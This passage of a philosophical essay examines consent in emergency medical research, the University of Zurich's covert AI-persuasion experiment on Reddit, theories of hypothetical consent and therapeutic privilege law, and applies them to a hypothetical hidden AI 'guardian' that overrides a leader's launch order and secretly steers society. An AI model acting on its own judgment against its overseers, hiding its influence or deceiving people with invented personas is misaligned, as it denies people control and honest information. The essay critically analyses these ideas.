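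The PAMPer figures also come only from people who were willing to talk. Only 25.9% of the living patients with accurate contact details and 43.5% of the relatives took part. Thirty-two people refused, and seven found the patient's death too painful to discuss. Only nine interviews were with relatives of patients who had died. Their answers did not differ detectably from those of other relatives, but nine interviews are too few to rule out a difference. *Exploring the experiences of substitute decision-makers with an exception to consent* (Parker, de Laat and Schwartz, 2016) describes a better plan for a Canadian trial in children with septic shock, which was to invite every parent to an interview, including those who had withdrawn their child and those whose child had died.

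A withdrawal rate below 1% therefore shows that few people object strongly enough to act once the treatment is over, not that 99% would have agreed beforehand. Eight of the 93 people in the PAMPer survey said they would have opted out, even though most of those interviewed were glad about how things had turned out.

### Can later approval justify an earlier act?

Suppose a woman hides her drunk friend's car keys. He is furious that night but thanks her in the morning. Rosemary Carter's "Justifying Paternalism" (1977) treats such later consent as a justification. On her view, interfering with someone for his own good normally violates his right to decide, but he can give up that right by consenting, even after the act.

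This fits the way many people feel about being rescued. It also takes the person's own judgment seriously, because the man decides whether his friend did right. But his friend has to act before he decides. If two people hide keys from equally drunk friends, and only one friend is later grateful, it seems odd to say that only one of the people who hid the keys acted well. When the man's friend acted, she could only predict that he would approve. That prediction may be a good reason to act, but it is a different justification from his actual consent.

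Approval also depends on how the trial turns out. Campwala and colleagues first asked people about the PAMPer trial without mentioning its results. They then revealed that plasma had reduced deaths by 9.8 percentage points, and agreement with being personally enrolled without consent rose from 88.2% to 94.6%. When they asked people to imagine that the plasma had made no difference or done harm, agreement fell to 79.6%. The decision to enrol these patients was the same in every version. If later approval justified the trial, the researchers would have been more justified in 2014 because of results they learned years afterwards.

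The most serious objection to Carter's view is that the intervention may itself produce the approval. Any plausible version of the view must exclude brainwashing. A harder case is a boy whose uncle sends him to a strict religious school against his will. He becomes devout and is sincerely grateful, but he might have been just as grateful if his uncle had sent him to a school of a rival faith. His gratitude is evidence that the school was effective, but it is little evidence of whether his uncle had the right to send him.

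Rejecting all approval that depends on the intervention would be too strict. A patient saved by plasma can approve of the trial only because the plasma kept her alive, but it did not change what she values. She judges the trial by roughly the standards she had before the crash, whereas the boy judges his school by standards he learned there.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

AI can change people's opinions without their knowing it is involved. In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members, disclosed that researchers at the University of Zurich had been experimenting on it. Members of the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over about four months, the researchers used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments and counted how often users said a comment had changed their mind.

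Some comments were generic. For others, a second AI model guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, so that the argument could be tailored to that person. The accounts also used invented identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. According to the researchers' draft results, the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. The researchers told the moderators only after they had collected the data.

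Many users were angry, and some felt that the researchers had violated a place where they talked honestly about painful things. The moderators filed a complaint, noting that the forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and asked the university to stop publication. The university's ethics commission had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the complaint, the university formally warned the lead researcher but said that the study had produced important insights at minimal risk and that blocking publication would be disproportionate. Reddit's chief lawyer then called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal action. The researchers decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews, including consultation with online communities.

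Research that deceives people can be acceptable. The Government of Canada's policy, which did not apply in Zurich, allows it when the risk is minimal, the research question cannot be answered properly with prior consent, and researchers explain the deception as soon as possible afterwards. Participants should normally be able to withdraw their data at that point. The Zurich researchers could argue that users who knew about the AI would have reacted differently, but they could have recruited volunteers who agreed to receive AI comments at unannounced times, or asked the moderators first. It is also hard to call the risk minimal when an AI posing as a rape survivor argues with people who may be survivors themselves.

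The users who protested could still judge the experiment by their own standards, because it was about their opinions on subjects other than secret persuasion by AI. If the accounts had spent those months arguing that such persuasion is harmless, some users might not have minded when they learned of the experiment, but their indifference would have been weak evidence that it was acceptable.

### Could the guardian tell people afterwards?

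A hidden guardian could promise to reveal itself one day and let people decide whether to keep it. Hospital researchers can take a month to reach a patient, but the guardian could tell everyone on Earth within hours, in their own language and with the evidence. If most people were grateful, it could claim the kind of consent Carter describes.

| Condition | Single rescue | Standing guidance |
|---|---|---|
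| A chance to refuse in advance | Not met | Not met |
| Someone can object in time | Not met | Not met |
| Notice at the earliest feasible moment | Met as written, if it reveals itself once the danger is over | Not met |
| Freedom to leave without penalty | Met in purpose only, if people can switch it off | Not met |

People cannot opt out of a guardian they have never heard of, as they can opt out of an emergency trial by wearing a bracelet. They may still have objected to something like it. In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They were presumably worried about an AI that starts a war, and might have welcomed one that stopped a mistaken launch. The guardian would be as unsure of their wishes as the surgeon who finds an old Jehovah's Witness card with a line through it, but it has had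 years to ask what they meant. Even if it warned the leader during the crisis and he told it to stay out, it would block the launch.

After a single rescue, the guardian could tell people as soon as both sides had stood down, but it might prefer to wait because the news would cause panic. Canada's policy accepts a version of this reason. In one of its examples, researchers test hair clippings from barber shops for environmental toxins without asking anyone, partly because asking could cause a general panic. But the clippings pose no risk to anyone, and researchers who want to skip the debriefing must still plan to get information about the study to the people or communities involved. The fear of panic could justify a delay of some days while the guardian worked out how to break the news, but it would not justify never telling people.

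People's approval after a rescue would be fairly trustworthy, because blocking one launch would change their values little. But they would be grateful, and the PAMPer answers suggest that gratitude raises approval of the method as well as the result. In a fair vote, people would therefore be asked whether an AI should be allowed to act like this when it might be wrong.

Unlike a patient in a trial, a person cannot individually withdraw from a world in which an AI watches over the launch systems. The closest equivalent is a collective vote, but opponents of the guardian who lost the vote would still live under it. The vote would also be meaningless unless people could shut the guardian down without its cooperation.

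Standing guidance fails even if the guardian keeps its promise after thirty years. At about 60 million deaths a year, some 1.8 billion people would have died without finding out. The survivors would vote on the guardian with opinions formed under its influence. Even if it never tried to make them like it, its choices about which candidates did well and which research got money would have affected what schools taught, what the news covered and what people thought of as normal. Anyone under thirty would have known nothing else. With no unguided country for comparison, neither the voters nor the guardian could work out how much of a 90% vote in favour was due to its influence.

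The guardian would also choose when to ask for consent, so it could reveal itself the week after ending a famine, when approval would be highest. Fixing the date at the outset, with an announcement that the guardian could not cancel, would remove that advantage. Setting the date one year away rather than thirty would also leave people's judgment much less altered.

People might not be free to reject the guardian in a late vote. If treaties and food supplies had come to depend on its daily adjustments, switching it off could bring back the wars and famines it had prevented. A patient who leaves a trial goes back to ordinary care, but people would have the same freedom only if the guardian had kept their own institutions able to manage without it.

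## Hypothetical consent

A patient's later gratitude cannot guide the people who enroll her in a study. In the ambulance, they can at most ask whether she would have agreed. Hypothetical consent is the agreement a person would have given under suitable conditions, although no one asked her. It is a natural explanation of why emergency research can be right, but there are competing explanations, and the guardian is easier to justify under some of them than others.

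Suppose paramedics reach a woman who is bleeding heavily after a crash. Her hospital is testing a clotting drug against a placebo, every patient also gets standard care, and the researchers have fully complied with the 1996 rule. She is unconscious, so the researchers enrol her without asking. This might be right because she would have agreed, because it infringes no important right of hers, or because other people have protected her from unreasonable risk. These three reasons usually lead to the same decision, but they lead to different decisions when a patient would have refused.

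### The consent substitute model

Emily Largent, David Wendler, Ezekiel Emanuel and Franklin Miller published the consent substitute model in 2010, when, in their view, no justification for emergency research without consent had won wide acceptance. As Sahan and colleagues describe it, their argument starts from ordinary emergency care. A doctor may treat an unconscious patient because a reasonable person in the patient's position would agree. People want very different things from life, but in an emergency most people's interests converge on welfare and survival. Largent and her colleagues then argue that a trial can be equivalent to care if it meets five conditions, so a reasonable person who would accept the care would also accept the trial.

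Shortened from the version in *Ethical considerations in conducting surgical research in severe complicated intra-abdominal sepsis*, the conditions are:

1. Responsiveness: the experimental treatment addresses an urgent medical need of the patients.
2. Comparable risks and benefits: the balance is favourable, and at least as favourable as that of the alternatives.
3. No conflicting preferences: there is no compelling reason to think that taking part conflicts with the patients' values or interests.
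4. Minimal net risk: the procedures that do not benefit the patients, such as extra blood samples, add no more than minimal risk in total.
5. Prompt consent: the researchers ask for consent to any further research procedures as soon as possible.

Together, these conditions are supposed to respect the patient's autonomy and protect her well-being, as informed consent normally does. *Navigating ethical challenges of conducting randomized clinical trials on COVID-19* claims only that they may do so "to some extent". That caution is sensible, because most of the conditions concern well-being. Autonomy depends on the conditions about conflicting preferences and prompt consent, and prompt consent comes after she has been given the drug. If the woman carries no card and no one can find her family, she meets the condition about conflicting preferences by default, whatever she believes.

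The argument still works well for most patients. If the trial offers a balance of risk and benefit at least as good as standard care, a patient's wish to survive gives her no reason to refuse it, but she can have other reasons. The people who asked for "NO STUDY" bracelets presumably wanted to survive as much as anyone else, yet most of the bracelet requesters surveyed objected to any research without consent. Most people in surveys accept enrolment for themselves, and *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent* (Eussen, van de Koolwijk and colleagues) found general approval among patients and relatives in a resuscitation trial. Neither finding applies to the people who disagree.

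The premise about the reasonable person can therefore be a prediction, which is right about most patients and wrong about some, or a standard, which implies that anyone who would refuse is unreasonable. But a Jehovah's Witness can refuse blood without having to convince her doctors that she is being reasonable.

Largent and her colleagues address this through the condition about conflicting preferences. Sahan and colleagues object that the condition relies on signs chosen in advance, such as a bracelet or a do-not-resuscitate order, and so misses other things a clinician might learn about the patient. But even a limited check is better than none. The AMA's nine criteria for emergency research cover matters such as fair randomisation and informing the representatives of patients who die, but none concerns a conflict with the patient's known values.

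In 2020, Langlois, Armstrong and Siriwardena compared national and international laws, regulations and guidelines with the model's five conditions, and found only one document that met them all. There were also considerable differences among the documents, especially between national and international ones, which may have held back cross-border emergency trials. The review recommends adding more specific provisions on emergency research to the two most used international documents, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Guideline for Good Clinical Practice.

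The review came before the 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki, so the count applies to older texts. The count also cannot establish whether the model is correct, because a regulator might leave out a condition by oversight or allow the research for reasons unrelated to what the patient would have said.

### Rights and risk

Franklin Miller later helped to develop a different account. Gelinas, Wertheimer and Miller (2016), in *When and Why Is Research without Consent Permissible?*, looked for a general justification of research without consent, which they thought bioethics lacked. On their account, researchers may go ahead if getting consent is impracticable and the research infringes no right of the participants. If it does infringe a right, the infringement must also be minor and outweighed by the expected social value of the research.

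For example, a researcher who counts cyclists wearing helmets on a public road presumably infringes no one's rights. If she reads old hospital records without permission, she may infringe a right to privacy, but only slightly, and a study that could save many lives might outweigh that infringement.

The account is harder to apply to the bleeding woman, perhaps because it starts from research on competent adults. Injecting her with an unproven drug affects her body, over which people usually have strong rights. If the infringement is serious, the account forbids a trial that seems acceptable. One could call the infringement minor because her prospects with the drug are as good as with standard care, but then the justification rests mainly on protecting her from risk. Or one could say that the injection infringes no right because she would have agreed to it, but that relies on hypothetical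 consent again.

The account adds the benefit to future patients to the justification for the research. In the consent substitute model, that benefit does not help to explain why a patient who wants to survive would agree. Gelinas and his colleagues also limit this social value, which can outweigh only minor infringements.

In 2002, Andrew McRae and Charles Weijer relied directly on protection from risk. They called emergency patients "arguably the most vulnerable class of potential research participants" because they cannot consent, and wanted stringent protections in addition to those in the 1996 rule. According to Sahan and colleagues, McRae and Weijer's method assesses two kinds of procedure separately. Anything that might help the patient, such as the clotting drug, must pass the test of equipoise among clinicians. For anything that serves only the research, such as an additional brain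 scan, the IRB must decide whether the researchers have minimised the risk. This separation prevents a drug's possible benefits from being used to justify a dangerous scan that does nothing for the patient.

An analysis of risk requires no guess about the woman's opinions, which is an advantage when nobody knows them. But if she is wearing a "NO STUDY" bracelet, it cannot explain why the researchers should leave her out, because the drug is as risky for her as for the next patient. That explanation has to give weight to her own view. If she is unconscious and has left no sign of her view, the closest substitute is what she would have said if asked.

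### Dworkin's objection

The best-known objection to relying on what people would have said comes from political philosophy. John Rawls argued that the principles of a just society are the ones people would choose if they did not know their own position in it. Ronald Dworkin replied in "The Original Position" that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, so it cannot bind anyone even weakly.

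Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, examines the same objection, that consent is the use of a power and a power has no effect until someone uses it. Your neighbour might have sold you his car last spring if you had asked, but that doesn't entitle you to take it now. Enoch compares hypothetical consent to hypothetical water, which does nothing for a thirsty person.

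Enoch also sets out a second objection, which he calls the Transitivity Argument. Suppose an unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion.

1. The transfusion is permissible because she would have agreed to it.
2. She would have agreed because she wants to live and cares about her family.
3. If A holds because of B, and B holds because of C, then A holds because of C.
4. The transfusion is therefore permissible because she wants to live and cares about her family.
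5. Her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

Together, the objections leave hypothetical consent with very little role in justifying treatment. Consent may matter because it engages the patient's will, which an agreement she never gave does not do. If it matters instead because she has good reasons to agree, the doctor can act on those reasons directly.

### Enoch's defence

Enoch rejects only the last step of the Transitivity Argument. Different patients might agree to a transfusion out of fear of death, obedience to doctors or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. The transfusion may be permissible in every case simply because the patient would have agreed, so the doctor does not need to know which reason applies. Enoch compares this with explanations in science. Several physical structures might make a substance soluble in water, but a biologist explaining its effect on a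 cell may need to know only that it dissolves.

An appeal to hypothetical consent depends on which conditions we imagine. It works fairly well for "if she had been conscious" or "if he had known that the bridge was unsafe". It works less well for "if he had been rational", because we may then be asking only what he has good reason to do, and his own consent plays no part.

Enoch answers the objection that hypothetical consent is no consent by asking why actual consent matters. He imagines two unconscious patients who would refuse a transfusion if they were awake. One is terrified of needles and wishes he weren't. The other is a Christian Scientist whose faith, in this example, forbids the transfusion. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the man who fears needles. He is unsure about the Christian Scientist but confident that treating her is more morally problematic. The man regards his fear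 as something to overcome, whereas her faith is part of how she understands herself.

Enoch concludes that autonomy covers two concerns. "Nonalienation" means that a person's life fits her deep commitments, and "sovereignty" means that she has the last say. If Enoch asks his daughter for the salt and she withholds it for the sake of his health, she threatens none of his deep commitments, but she overrides a decision that is his to make. Hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy nonalienation, because a doctor who treats an unconscious patient as she would have wanted is following her commitments. It cannot satisfy sovereignty, because the patient has not made a decision.

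This explains why hypothetical consent seems reasonable in an ambulance. An unconscious patient cannot decide for herself, so following her commitments is the best way left to respect her. But if she signed a card last year refusing blood, she has already decided, and a doctor who respects the card is following her decision, not just predicting her wishes.

Enoch finds it unclear what to say about one case. A deeply committed Christian Scientist is unconscious, but if he had been awake, he would have given in to the fear of death and asked for the transfusion, against his deepest commitment. The case matters for the guardian because even knowing exactly what someone would say does not always settle how to treat him.

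### Evidence and authorization

When a friend agrees to lend you her bicycle, she authorizes you to take it and also gives you evidence that she doesn't need it today. A good prediction can replace that evidence, as her diary might have, but it can't replace her authorization.

In an example by Japa Pallikkathayil that Enoch mentions, you want to borrow a book from the office of a colleague who is away. He would gladly have lent it if you had asked, but he would resent your taking it without asking. Even though you correctly predict that he would say yes, taking the book wrongs him, or at least gives him a fair complaint.

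Emergency research has a similar case. In a 2019 paper that Sahan and colleagues discuss, Vorholt and Dickert argue that researchers should respect "uninformed refusals". A patient might object to a trial without understanding what it involves, or a relative might object while knowing only some of her preferences. Such an objection is poor evidence of what the patient would choose if she understood the trial, so researchers could discount it if consent mattered only as evidence. If it should keep her out of the trial anyway, a likely reason is that people have some authority over what happens to their bodies even when they are badly informed.

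The consent substitute model survives Dworkin's objection if it is read as an account of evidence. Predicting that the bleeding woman would consent does not give the researchers her permission, but they can still use the best evidence of what she values, respect any known refusal, and ask her as soon as she can answer. This is a good justification for acting without consent when a patient cannot decide for herself, but a much weaker one when she could.

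### From a haemorrhage to a nuclear launch

None of these writers was discussing a hidden AI, so applying their accounts to one extends their arguments. The extension is most plausible for the single rescue. Almost everyone wants to survive a haemorrhage and to avoid dying in a nuclear war that starts by mistake. People who disagree about religion, taxes and the proper size of the state can agree on this. The inference from "a reasonable person would want this" to "these people would want this" is therefore about as strong as it is for a patient in an ambulance.

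The leader about to give the order also resembles a man in one of Enoch's examples, who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge. No one there speaks his language well enough to warn him in time, so a bystander holds him back. The man hasn't consented and is trying to cross, but he would have changed his plans if he had known the bridge was unsafe. The leader would presumably change his plans too if he knew that the warning was false. The guardian only has to imagine the leader as better informed about one fact, not as wiser or kinder. The comparison holds only if the guardian can't warn the leader in time.

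A few people might sincerely believe that no machine should ever interfere with nuclear weapons, even to prevent a war. Researchers can exclude known objectors from a trial, but the guardian can't save a city without also saving the objectors who live there. Still, an objector's refusal has much less authority than that of a patient who refuses blood, because the patient is deciding about her own life and the objector would also be deciding about everyone else's. The rescue can therefore be justified even without his hypothetical consent.

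The account by Gelinas and colleagues is also fairly favourable to the rescue. No leader has a right to kill millions of people because of a faulty sensor, and blocking the order may infringe at most a nation's right to control its own weapons. Whether consent was impracticable depends on how long the guardian had existed before the crisis. McRae and Weijer's method is less favourable, because it relies on clinicians and a review board, and the guardian has no equivalent of either. To spot the crisis in time, the guardian might also have watched millions of private conversations that turned out to be irrelevant. Because McRae and Weijer distinguish between procedures, that surveillance would need its own justification, and the lives saved would not be enough to excuse it.

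The premise that people's interests converge is much weaker for standing guidance. The guardian's advocate could say that the guardian pursues only goods people agree on, such as health and peace, but governments mostly have to choose between goods, and people disagree about the choices. Voters would disagree, for example, about whether to accept slower medical progress for fewer famines. A religious minority might prefer to stay poor if growth meant losing its schools. Reasonable people also disagree about whether they would want an AI to steer them in secret at all. Some might find this comforting, while others would hate it even if the AI gave them everything else they wanted.

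The guardian could reply that people would agree if they were rational enough. Enoch's defence of hypothetical consent is weakest under this kind of condition. If the guardian imagines a voter without his loyalties, his religion and his mistakes, it may find that he agrees with all its policies, but then it is only consulting its own opinion of what is best. Hypothetical consent suits the single rescue better, because "he would have agreed if there had been time to ask" is a claim about the person as he actually is.

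Gelinas and colleagues' account also creates a problem for the guardian. A right to take part in choosing one's government is not minor, so on this account even enormous benefits would not outweigh its infringement. The advocate might answer that each act of guidance is small, such as moving 1% of a research budget, but thousands of small acts over thirty years could decide how a country develops. Similarly, a tenant whose landlord enters the flat for five minutes every day objects to the whole arrangement, even if each visit is harmless.

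Enoch thinks sovereignty is especially important in politics. He allows that fitting everyone's deep commitments would count in favour of a political arrangement. But a dictatorship that fitted them without giving anyone a say would still be a dictatorship. Standing guidance is at best a dictatorship of this kind. It may not even fit everyone's deep commitments, because some people are deeply committed to governing themselves. For them, secret guidance would violate nonalienation as well as sovereignty.

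### Could the guardian predict everyone's answer?

A doctor guesses what an unconscious patient would say partly from what most people say, and sometimes she is wrong. A superintelligence might know each person well enough to predict exactly what they would say. It would then not need to ask what a reasonable person would say, and disagreement between people would not be a problem, because it would have a separate, correct answer for each of eight billion people.

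Suppose the guardian can predict what people would say about its help after thinking the question over. It could not then use the emergency researchers' excuse that they cannot tell which patients would refuse. If 2% of the world's population would refuse the guardian's help, it would know which 160 million people it was steering against their will. A hospital with that knowledge could leave the refusers out of its trial, but the guardian cannot exempt one person from a treaty or a national budget. More accurate predictions would therefore make its ongoing guidance harder to justify to these people.

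The guardian also has to choose which answer to predict, because the same person might welcome an AI's help during a famine and reject it in a calm year, just as Enoch's believer might give in when he is close to death. The guardian could look for the answer that best fits the person's deep commitments, but then it would have to judge which commitments are deep. Enoch warns that we might not want even a state to make such judgments about its citizens.

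The guardian may also have helped to form the opinions it consults, as with a vote after thirty years of guidance. Enoch's *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020) starts from the idea that consent is extremely important but often suspicious, then discusses adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to the options they have. The guardian could instead rely on what people would have said the day before it began its work, but this would not cover anyone born later.

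Even if everyone would say yes, and nothing has distorted their answers, the guardian must still have predicted the answer to the right question. The absent colleague would have answered "May I borrow your book?" differently from "May I take your book without asking you?" The guardian needs a yes to "May an AI guide your society without ever telling you?", and many people who would accept help from an AI they knew about might reject help that was kept secret from them.

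If everyone would accept even that, the guardian would have the strongest case that hypothetical consent can provide. No one could complain that it had gone against their values, though they could still complain that they had not decided anything. The same complaint would apply if a government predicted every vote correctly, canceled the election and installed the candidate who would have won.

Even if the result of an election were certain, holding it would add at least a decision that binds the people in power. When voters remove a government, ministers who refuse to leave are openly breaking the law, and other people can act against them. When the guardian predicts that people would now tell it to stop, nothing happens unless it chooses to act on its prediction. It may always do so, but people would still depend entirely on its willingness.

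This matters much less in the single rescue, where people have no time to vote and an exact prediction of what they want would be better evidence than any surgeon has.

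## Therapeutic privilege in law and professional ethics

Therapeutic privilege lets a doctor withhold a fact from a patient who is able to decide, if learning it would harm the patient. The 1996 emergency-research rule, by contrast, lets researchers act without consent but never lets them hide the trial. Courts in the United States, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom have accepted some version of the privilege, but they word it differently and have rarely let a doctor rely on it.

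### The American cases

The AMA's code of 1847 gave doctors a "sacred duty" to avoid anything that might discourage a patient. Doctors needed an exception only when courts began to require disclosure, and *The ill-informed* (Cave, 2017) recounts how the requirement and the exception developed together. In *Salgo* (1957), the court that coined the phrase "informed consent" also accepted that a doctor might withhold information that would cloud the patient's judgment or injure him. Three years later, the Supreme Court of Kansas thought there was "probably a privilege" to withhold a diagnosis of cancer if the news would seriously endanger the recovery of an "unstable, temperamental or severely depressed patient".

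Some judges went further. Rhode Island's Supreme Court allowed doctors to withhold information if they could show that doing so was in the patient's best interests, a standard that could cover almost anything a sincere doctor wanted to hide.

The leading American case began in 1959, when William Spence operated on the back of a 19-year-old, Jerry Canterbury. About 1% of such operations cause paralysis. Spence did not mention this to Canterbury, and when Canterbury's mother asked, he told her the operation was no more serious than any other. Canterbury left hospital partly paralysed. According to Hadskis (2018), in *A Critique of Canadian Jurisprudence on the Therapeutic Privilege Exception*, Spence kept the risk from all his patients because he thought that disclosing it might deter them from surgery they needed or cause psychological reactions that would spoil the result.

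In *Canterbury v Spence* (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington held that doctors must disclose the risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant. It allowed an exception where disclosure poses "such a threat of detriment to the patient" that it becomes "unfeasible or contraindicated from a medical point of view". The judges were thinking of patients who become too ill or distraught to decide rationally, whose distress interferes with treatment, or who might suffer psychological damage.

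They also set limits, since otherwise the privilege "might devour the disclosure rule itself". The privilege applies only if the doctor foresees a "menacing" reaction from the patient. He may not stay silent simply because she might refuse a treatment he thinks she needs. Even when the privilege applies, he may have to tell a close relative and seek consent that way.

The court accepted in principle one of Spence's reasons for staying silent and rejected the other. The accepted reason failed for lack of evidence, because nothing suggested that Canterbury was emotionally fragile, and Spence had no apparent reason for not telling Canterbury's mother. The court said a jury should decide whether Spence's silence was reasonable. Spence eventually won, according to an obituary of Canterbury in Valley News, but other courts adopted the principles of the 1972 decision.

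### Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom

The Supreme Court of Canada addressed therapeutic privilege in a single sentence of *Reibl v Hughes* (1980). It said that emotional factors might leave a patient "unable to cope with facts relevant to recommended surgery or treatment", and that the doctor may then be justified in "withholding or generalizing information" that he would otherwise have to give in more detail. Nothing suggested that the patient in that case was unable to cope.

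The High Court of Australia's *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992) concerned Maree Whitaker, who was almost blind in her right eye. Her surgeon offered to improve its appearance but did not tell her that the operation could set off a reaction in the other eye. The headnote in Medical Law Reports' *Rogers v Whitaker* (1993) gives the risk as 1 in 14,000. The reaction occurred, and she became almost totally blind. The court ruled in her favour. In a passage quoted in the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the majority wrote that telling patients about risks takes no special medical skill, except where there is "a particular danger" that full information "will harm an unusually nervous, disturbed or volatile patient". Justice Gaudron, writing separately, would have allowed an exception to the duty to inform only in a medical emergency or where the patient's ability to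 take in and evaluate the information is in doubt.

Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was anxious about giving birth. Women in her position had a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk because, she testified, most women who were told about it would ask for a caesarean section, which she believed was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with cerebral palsy. The official British test at the time allowed doctors to withhold most risks if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same. The UK Supreme Court replaced it with a test close to the Australian one, but added that doctors may withhold a risk when they reasonably consider that disclosing it would be "seriously detrimental to the patient's health".

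The judges called this the "therapeutic exception". Cave suspects they dropped the word "privilege" because it implied a special status for doctors. The judges declined to discuss the exception's scope in detail, because the obstetrician had plainly been trying to prevent the patient from making a choice and could not have relied on it.

None of these four courts found that the exception applied to the patient in its case. The judges described the exception in passing and didn't have to decide a difficult case, which helps explain why so many details remain unsettled.

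### The conditions and how settled they are

On most accounts, the harm from disclosure must be serious. The judges in *Canterbury v Spence* required a menacing reaction, and the UK Supreme Court required serious detriment, although three paragraphs earlier it wrote only "detrimental". The Canadian and Australian formulas do not make clear how serious the harm must be. The Law Handbook (2024), a guide to Australian law, describes the privilege as a "limited discretion" to withhold information that may harm the person.

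*McInerney v MacDonald* (1992), a Canadian case about access to medical records, offers a clearer standard. The Supreme Court of Canada held that patients may see their own records unless there is "a significant likelihood of a substantial adverse effect" on their physical, mental or emotional health. Hadskis wants courts to use the same threshold for therapeutic privilege and to require that the effect be prolonged. The privilege would then not apply to a patient who would have one terrible night and recover.

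The harm must also come from the information itself. If a patient hears about a risk, calmly refuses an operation and dies of her disease, her death results from the refusal, not the information. A related condition is that the doctor must not withhold information to stop the patient refusing treatment. The American and British courts both say this explicitly, so it is formally among the best-settled conditions.

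Yet an Australian court accepted the privilege in a case that seems to break both of these conditions. In *Battersby v Tottman* (1985), doctors gave a psychotic and suicidal woman a drug without warning her that it could damage her eyesight. If warned, she would probably have stopped taking it and might then have killed herself, so the danger came from going without the drug rather than from the shock of the news. The decision is easier to defend on the ground that her illness may have prevented her from weighing the risk. Cave thinks an English court could now approach such a case this way.

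Courts have fairly consistently required a judgment about the particular patient. In 2004 an English judge heard a case about hospitals that had kept tissue from dead children without telling the parents. The defendants argued that the news might have caused psychiatric harm. The judge rejected this argument because nobody seemed to have considered the families case by case. In Hawaii, an appeal court ordered a new trial in the case of a doctor who had not disclosed the risks of an antipsychotic drug, because his evidence did not show that his reasons were specific to that patient.

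Courts have said less about withholding only the harmful part of the information. The Canadian word "generalizing" suggests that a doctor might describe a fact in general terms instead of omitting it, and a New York statute lets doctors adapt the "manner and extent" of what they tell patients. In England and Wales, a patient's consent is valid only if she knows in broad terms what the procedure is. The therapeutic exception applies to the separate duty to disclose risks, so a surgeon may be able to withhold the risk of a complication but must still explain what the operation is.

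The least settled condition is that someone must review the decision to withhold information, and that the withholding must end as soon as is safe. None of the four tests requires a second opinion or a plan for telling the patient later. Some American decisions offer some support for the condition. A New York court accepted that doctors might withhold information about psychiatric treatment at least temporarily, while the patient was acutely ill. A federal appeals court in 2014 described the privilege as letting doctors "decline or at least wait to convey" information.

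Judges normally review a doctor's silence about a risk only if the patient sues. Under *Canterbury v Spence*, she cannot win unless that risk has harmed her. If a complication affects one patient in a hundred, the other 99 may never learn that the doctor withheld the risk, and no court will examine the doctor's reasons in their cases.

When a case reaches court, the American judges expect the doctor to produce evidence for the privilege, because usually only the doctor has that evidence. The Canadian court seems to agree. The British judges did not say who has the burden of proof, but Cave thinks it would probably fall on the doctor.

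### When the patient asks directly

In the British case *Sidaway* (1985), Lord Bridge said that if a patient apparently of sound mind asks directly about a risk, such as whether an operation could paralyse her, the doctor must answer "both truthfully and as fully as the questioner requires". Read literally, this means that a doctor cannot use therapeutic privilege to withhold the answer. But in *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), Australian judges discussing the *Sidaway* speeches described the duty to answer truthfully as "subject to the therapeutic privilege". The patient in that case, Whitaker, had asked about possible complications, though not specifically about her other eye.

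Cave explains why it is hard to settle whether the exception still applies when a patient asks about risks. If the exception exists to protect the patient's interests, her asking should arguably make no difference, since the answer would be just as harmful. But by asking, she has shown that the information matters to her, and a doctor who answers falsely is lying rather than just staying silent. The doctor could take a middle position by saying that there are some rare risks she would prefer to discuss tomorrow, when the patient's husband is there. This is honest, and it tells the patient that there is something to learn, so she can insist on hearing it now.

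### A patient with unstable heart disease

Suppose a man of 60 has unstable heart disease and needs an operation within two days. The operation carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of paralysis. Last night a nurse mentioned that heart surgery sometimes causes strokes. The man panicked, his heart went into a dangerous rhythm, and the team had to shock it back to normal. His doctor fears that hearing about paralysis would do the same or worse. She has tried a sedative and asked his wife to help her talk to him, but he still becomes dangerously agitated when they begin to discuss complications. She explains what the operation is for, tells him it has serious risks and describes the alternative of drug treatment, but leaves out paralysis. She records her reasons, a colleague agrees with them, and she plans to tell him about the risk as soon as his heart can stand it.

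The doctor first has to ask whether the risk is important enough to disclose. Hadskis insists that this comes before any question about the patient's anxiety. A Canadian court treated a 1 in 500 risk of paralysis as material, and the Australian court took the same view of a much smaller risk to Whitaker's sight. A reasonable heart patient would probably want to know about a 1 in 1,000 risk of paralysis, so the doctor needs an exception to withhold it.

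She would have a good case under the American and British tests, because the danger is grave and comes from the news itself, and she has strong evidence about this particular man. Justice Gaudron's version is less favourable to her, because the man can understand the information and two days may be too long to count as an emergency. The Canadian wording also fits poorly, because it covers people who cannot cope "because of emotional factors", and this man's main problem is his heart.

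In each row of the table, one fact changes and the rest of the story stays the same.

| Changed fact | Does the privilege still apply? |
|---|---|
| The news would upset him and cost him a night's sleep, but would not endanger his heart | No, because the harm is not serious |
| He would take the news calmly and then refuse the operation | No, because the doctor would be preventing his choice |
| The doctor never tells any heart patient about paralysis | No, because she has made no judgment about him |
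| She also hides the alternative of drugs, which would not frighten him | Not for the alternative |
| The operation can safely wait a month, and his heart should be stable by then | Probably not, because she could wait and tell him |
| His heart becomes stable before the operation, but she still says nothing | No, because her reason has gone |
| He asks whether the operation could paralyse him | Disputed |

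The second row is harder to apply than it looks. Fear might both strain his heart and make him refuse, and a doctor who wants the operation to go ahead can easily persuade herself that she is thinking only of his heart. She could ask herself whether she would still keep quiet if she knew he would agree to the operation anyway. If she would tell him in that case, she is keeping quiet to prevent his refusal.

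If his heart becomes stable only after the operation, she can still tell him what she left out, but it will be too late for him to decide whether to take the risk.

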